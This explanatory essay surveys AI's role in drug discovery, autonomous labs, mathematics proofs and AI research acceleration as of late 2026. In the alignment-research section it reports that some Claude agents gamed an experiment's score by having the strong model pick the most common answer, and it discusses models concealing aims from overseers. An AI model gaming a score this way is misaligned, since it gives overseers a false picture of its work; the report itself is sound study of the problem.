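No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis treatment. In *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, Gardner (2026) reported in June that it beat Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same protein, in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).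 One company dropped another candidate in phase 1, which tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and a third failed in phase 2a, an early test of whether a drug works.

It isn't clear that zasocitinib should count as "AI-discovered". Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the industry has no agreed standard for the term. Approval would be good evidence that computation can find a better molecule for a known target, but much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease nobody understands, which most of the grand promises require.

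The lack of approvals for AI-discovered drugs doesn't show that current AI is bad at finding them. If a candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the pipeline, one approved in late 2026 would have entered it in about 2019, long before today's models. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes a similar point about Moderna's cancer vaccine. Enthusiasts credited AI with discovering it, but its first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

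Drug researchers have piles of data but don't know how to clean it up and categorise it, or even whether anyone can, according to Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in Transformer. Better models may not be able to overcome this problem. AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank with protein structures in a standard format, and could check its predictions against real proteins. Nobody has anything comparable for cancer, which is over 200 different diseases. Researchers can't watch the cells in a patient's tumour evolve in detail, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it.

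Language models may be good at organizing old laboratory notebooks, but they can't recover measurements that nobody took. That makes the jump from 10% to 20% harder than it sounds. A model needs data from people to predict what a drug will do in people, and those data come largely from slow trials. Teslo proposes running many more small, early trials, designed to study the disease as well as test the drug.

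### The A-Lab and its new materials

Materials science should suit AI better because its experiments don't require recruiting patients. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, is a *self-driving laboratory*, where software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. The robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and use X-rays to identify what has formed. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days without human help.

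Chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London reviewed the results and concluded that the autonomous lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. They also found that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions, so many of the "new" compounds were probably disordered versions of known ones. *Nature* eventually corrected the paper (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The robots had made the samples in days, but the correction took about two years.

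AI systems can predict new materials faster than scientists can check them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

A widely quoted 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student reported that an AI tool had helped materials scientists discover 44% more materials, but MIT disowned the paper the next year, saying it had no confidence in the data.

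### Whether robots remove the limit

The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, Sisson reports, but the robots can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student gets an alert at night, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on.

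Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has gone further in biology, with a laboratory for baker's yeast that the university announced in September 2026. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which starts with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. One program looks for logical patterns in these facts, such as a group of mutant strains that all tolerate a certain poison badly. A statistical model then links each pattern to the level of an amino acid in the cells to produce a testable prediction, for example that extra arginine will make yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Language-model agents design the experiment and turn it into instructions for the machines. Robots grow the yeast, record its growth and prepare samples for chemical analysis. The system stores every result, including failures.

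The system generated 1,933 hypotheses. The group tested nine of the system's predictions, one of them with data the group already had. Even with robots, this laboratory had about 200 times as many hypotheses as tests, although the group deliberately tested only a few of the highest-ranked ones.

In three of the nine cases, the yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction. The cells also accumulated the added nutrient as predicted in only one of those three, arginine and caffeine, so the reasoning behind the other two was at least partly wrong. The third success followed an experiment with formic acid that contradicted the prediction. The system analysed the chemistry of the treated cells, chose aminoadipate as the most promising compound the laboratory had in stock, and predicted that it would protect them. Aminoadipate modestly improved growth under formic acid, by about 7% for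 each millimole per litre. The system had completed a full cycle of research and produced a result nobody had reported before, but all the hypotheses had the same simple form, and the language models struggled with more complicated ones.

People prepared the stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, moved files between computers that weren't connected and checked the proposed experiments for safety. Once they had set the scope, they didn't need to contribute any ideas. This almost reverses the usual promise that machines will do the drudgery and leave the thinking to people. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova nevertheless say that such systems will, for now, augment scientists, who still set priorities and judge what the results mean. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect that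 with better robots and laboratory layouts, people will no longer need to carry plates.

Robots can work through the night and run many experiments side by side, but they don't make yeast divide any faster. They therefore increase the number of experiments much more than they shorten each one. For materials or yeast, where a test takes hours or days, running more tests may be nearly as good as running faster ones. It helps far less with a study of ageing in monkeys, which takes years.

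The harder problem for robots is unwritten, tacit knowledge. Some of it is physical, like feeling an electrode go in at the wrong angle, and some is judgement, like suspecting a bad batch of chemicals when an experiment fails. In a classic study from the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from the published papers alone. The ones that got it working had been in contact with people who had already built one, although those people often couldn't say which detail mattered.

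An AI trained on papers is in much the same position as the laboratories that had only the papers. Automation partly solves this problem, because engineers have to specify every movement before a robot can perform it, and a system like the one at Chalmers then records what happened. But that works only for procedures robots can already carry out. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that engineers still can't reproduce anything like the human hand, and Transformer itself estimates that robots able to handle wriggling mouse pups are years or decades away. Amodei is more optimistic, and told Patel that powerful AI would revolutionise robotics too, perhaps with an extra year or two of delay. Nobody has tested that prediction yet, but AI's lack of tacit knowledge looks more like a gap in data and hardware than a permanent disadvantage.

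The US government is meanwhile trying to speed up research through automation. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In June 2026 its computing centre in Berkeley was still building Doudna, a supercomputer meant to link AI tools, instruments and data across the department. Doubling is a smaller goal than Amodei's tenfold, but it is still demanding. By Amdahl's law, AI can double the pace of a project only if it speeds up stages that take more than half of the project's time, and discovery took only a third of the time in the hypothetical drug project.

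## What is left for human researchers in mathematics and AI research?

Mathematics and most AI research can be done on a computer, so slow experiments limit these fields much less than they limit drug development. *Verification*, checking that a result is correct, is also unusually easy. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, and an AI researcher can often find out within hours whether a change to a small model raises its test scores. This lets developers train models by rewarding right answers automatically, and it lets agents try hundreds of approaches and discard the failures. AI systems have advanced furthest in these two fields, so they are the best places to see what people still contribute.

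### The theorems of 2026

In a February 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow compared AI in mathematics to an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature, formalising proofs and drafting papers. He quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics quite "safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. Fortnow didn't disagree, but he warned that the state of the art could change quickly.

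In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this "unit distance conjecture" in May, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Humans posed the question and explained the answer, but the model found the proof, which most mathematicians would have called the creative part.

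The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at it. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of about 42%. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers focused on specific gaps, and Lean checked the steps. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

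On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a matrix are sums of the same products and differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can find the permanent. Both companies supplied versions for the proof assistant Lean. Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

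In each case people had chosen the problem, usually decades earlier. Their part in checking proofs is shrinking. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have the important job of confirming that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verification, exposition and acceptance by the community. Lean is already taking over much of the verification, so people are left mostly with exposition.

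Credit is harder to divide. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted related results for two other systems of fluid equations, after about a year of working with commercial AI agents. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI chose the problem partly because of human judgement about what had become solvable. Three days after the announcement, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed a declaration that AI companies were harming mathematics by using mathematical problems as a benchmark.

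### What young mathematicians expect

Graduate students and postdocs lack the job security of famous mathematicians. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 of them at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

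The three mathematicians circulated the form through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and they describe the result as an informal temperature check. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

The question also combines two reasons for leaving. Some respondents feared that jobs would disappear. One imagined an administrator choosing between 2,000 for a professor's computing and 40,000 a year for a postdoc. Others might leave even if offered a job, because they don't enjoy what one called the "maximum AI" version of mathematics. Another respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, since somebody has to keep up with it. The 69.9% therefore measures expectations and morale,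 and isn't yet evidence of job losses.

AI has already changed how some researchers work. Several became reluctant to discuss unfinished projects because anyone who hears about a problem can try to solve it with an AI model. One said that after they presented work in progress to a visiting student, the student privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof for one of the problems.

### How far AI research has automated itself

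Outsiders see much less of the research inside AI companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, studying internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

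METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers can be fairly confident that AI is speeding up the research, but must largely take the size of the effect on trust.

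Doubling the pace of progress probably requires far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half the growth. If the growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

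rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, tripling the rate of research takes nine times as much labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The square root is also an assumption, and if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, researchers would need to be only about five times as productive. Even if the gain really were tenfold, we wouldn't know whether the people directing the agents still contribute anything.

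OpenAI has published better evidence on that point. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has met the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

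Agents were doing many of the tasks, but people still set the priorities, decided which results to pursue, and improved the results. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People were giving less help with failing experiments, though. Several teams had held regular sessions to help colleagues with them, but attendance fell during 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions.

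### If the research speeds itself up

Faster AI research would matter to every other science. If AI helps build a better AI, which then does research even faster, the time between machines needing supervision and people having nothing to add could be short. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because of progress in fields with checkable answers.

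The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is still a decade before Bostrom's 2050 and within the career of a student starting a PhD now. Both forecasts extrapolate from fields where computers can check the answers, and a faster AI researcher would still have to wait for clinical trials.

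Alignment research, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend, is harder to check than most AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment called "Automated Alignment Researchers", on how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising machines more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings, worked for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

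The best method recovered only 47% on coding problems that the agents hadn't worked on, and made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the strong model pick that answer instead of learning from its teacher.

The researchers caught this because they had a score and knew what cheating would look like. Sceptics reply that the important questions in alignment, such as whether a model is concealing its aims, have no such score. A wrong answer could look like a right one until someone relied on it, and an AI with bad aims would have a reason to give wrong answers. The case for a lasting human role is therefore stronger in alignment than in mathematics, provided people can detect errors that the machines miss. OpenAI itself says that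 more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Research taste

For now, people mostly provide direction. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI across the sciences, finds that the scientist's role can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Many scientists think they will keep defining the objective, because it takes research taste.

The Riemann work suggests the best objection, which is that a model that can explore 600 ideas needs much less taste in choosing them than a mathematician who can pursue only two a year. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis took no taste, since the employee only had to have heard of it. Taste matters more where each test is expensive, as in the Chalmers yeast laboratory, which had far more hypotheses than it could test.

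But machines can make some of those choices too. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Stanford that studies which sequences of coin flips seem more random to people. An agent writes rival theories as programs, generates 100 to 300 possible questions and calculates which would best tell the theories apart. The system then recruits participants online, analyses their answers and revises the theories. In each of three runs, which had three rounds of 40 people, it found a theory that fitted the data better than four simplified theories from the literature, though in one run only slightly. The best theory accounted for 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained. Collecting the data for a round took less than an hour.

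A formula can therefore handle one kind of taste, choosing the test that best separates known theories. It can't determine whether coin flips are worth studying, so the Stanford researchers made that choice themselves. OpenAI hopes to automate such choices too. Fortune (2026) describes the company's March 2028 target as a system that could set its own research questions. One of the young mathematicians already spends more time on the big picture and on formulating problems, because AI handles the details, but expects AI to become better at this work too within about a year.

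People using AI don't always show good taste either. Hao and colleagues linked AI to higher output and a narrower range of topics among scientists who still chose their own topics. The range probably narrows because AI works best where data are already plentiful, and each scientist gains by working there even if science as a whole loses. A respondent to the mathematics survey described a similar effect on a smaller scale, saying that it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after an AI has provided five. Someone should look for the sixth, but an AI instructed to avoid obvious ideas could do that.

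### Understanding

The best-known warning about understanding comes from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, who argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI can create "illusions of understanding". Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are limited to those that AI can test. They may also treat a tool as objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data. The narrowing of topics is roughly what the second illusion would produce.

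A proof that passes Lean is correct whether or not anyone understands it, but it doesn't supply the understanding. One respondent to the mathematics survey compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks, which you can cross safely without exploring the valley below or learning why the bridge had to be there. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task became "proof digestion", which covers everything between validating a proof and the community understanding it deeply, such as giving talks and writing textbooks. That would still be a real job, but quite different from the one mathematicians trained for.

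Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they couldn't prove themselves, so partial understanding is nothing new. AI can also explain papers, and another respondent now understands them much faster because they don't have to wait for an adviser to answer questions. The more serious objection is that people may want to understand science even though their understanding doesn't contribute to it. If a machine can prove the next theorem without us, our understanding of earlier theorems doesn't improve the result.

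At an OpenAI summit in August, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, told a story in which AI becomes robustly superhuman at mathematics but progress in the field stalls. He said it wasn't a prediction. The story starts with an explosion in the number of results, which is already happening.

Outside mathematics, scientists still need to understand their subject to catch errors, because fields such as biology have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Many researchers also have little experience with the newer systems. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, and PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use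 AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

### Training people who can judge

If people must judge what machines produce, they need training, and they have traditionally learned by doing work that AI now does better. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could do it easily today, but it gave the respondent a research project and a mentor, and the respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects. Another respondent has started asking AI to explain difficult arguments step by step, and finds that each shortcut makes the next paper harder to read unaided. The help sessions that OpenAI's researchers stopped attending may also have taught newcomers.

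Other respondents were less worried. One pointed out that calculators never stopped anyone from taking the time to understand mathematics if they wanted to. That is true, but schools still required children to learn arithmetic, and people didn't have to compete with calculators for jobs. Several respondents, however, felt they had to use AI to keep up with colleagues who publish more.

The case for training human researchers is strong as long as their judgement improves the results. It gets much weaker if review by AI agents becomes as reliable as review by experts. Even before then, a single university has little reason to pay for the training, because judgement takes a decade or more to develop and the person who develops it may leave. If a field needs 100 senior people who can tell a good result from a bad one, and one doctoral student in five learns to do so, it has to train 500 and pay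 them for years to do work that a machine could do faster.
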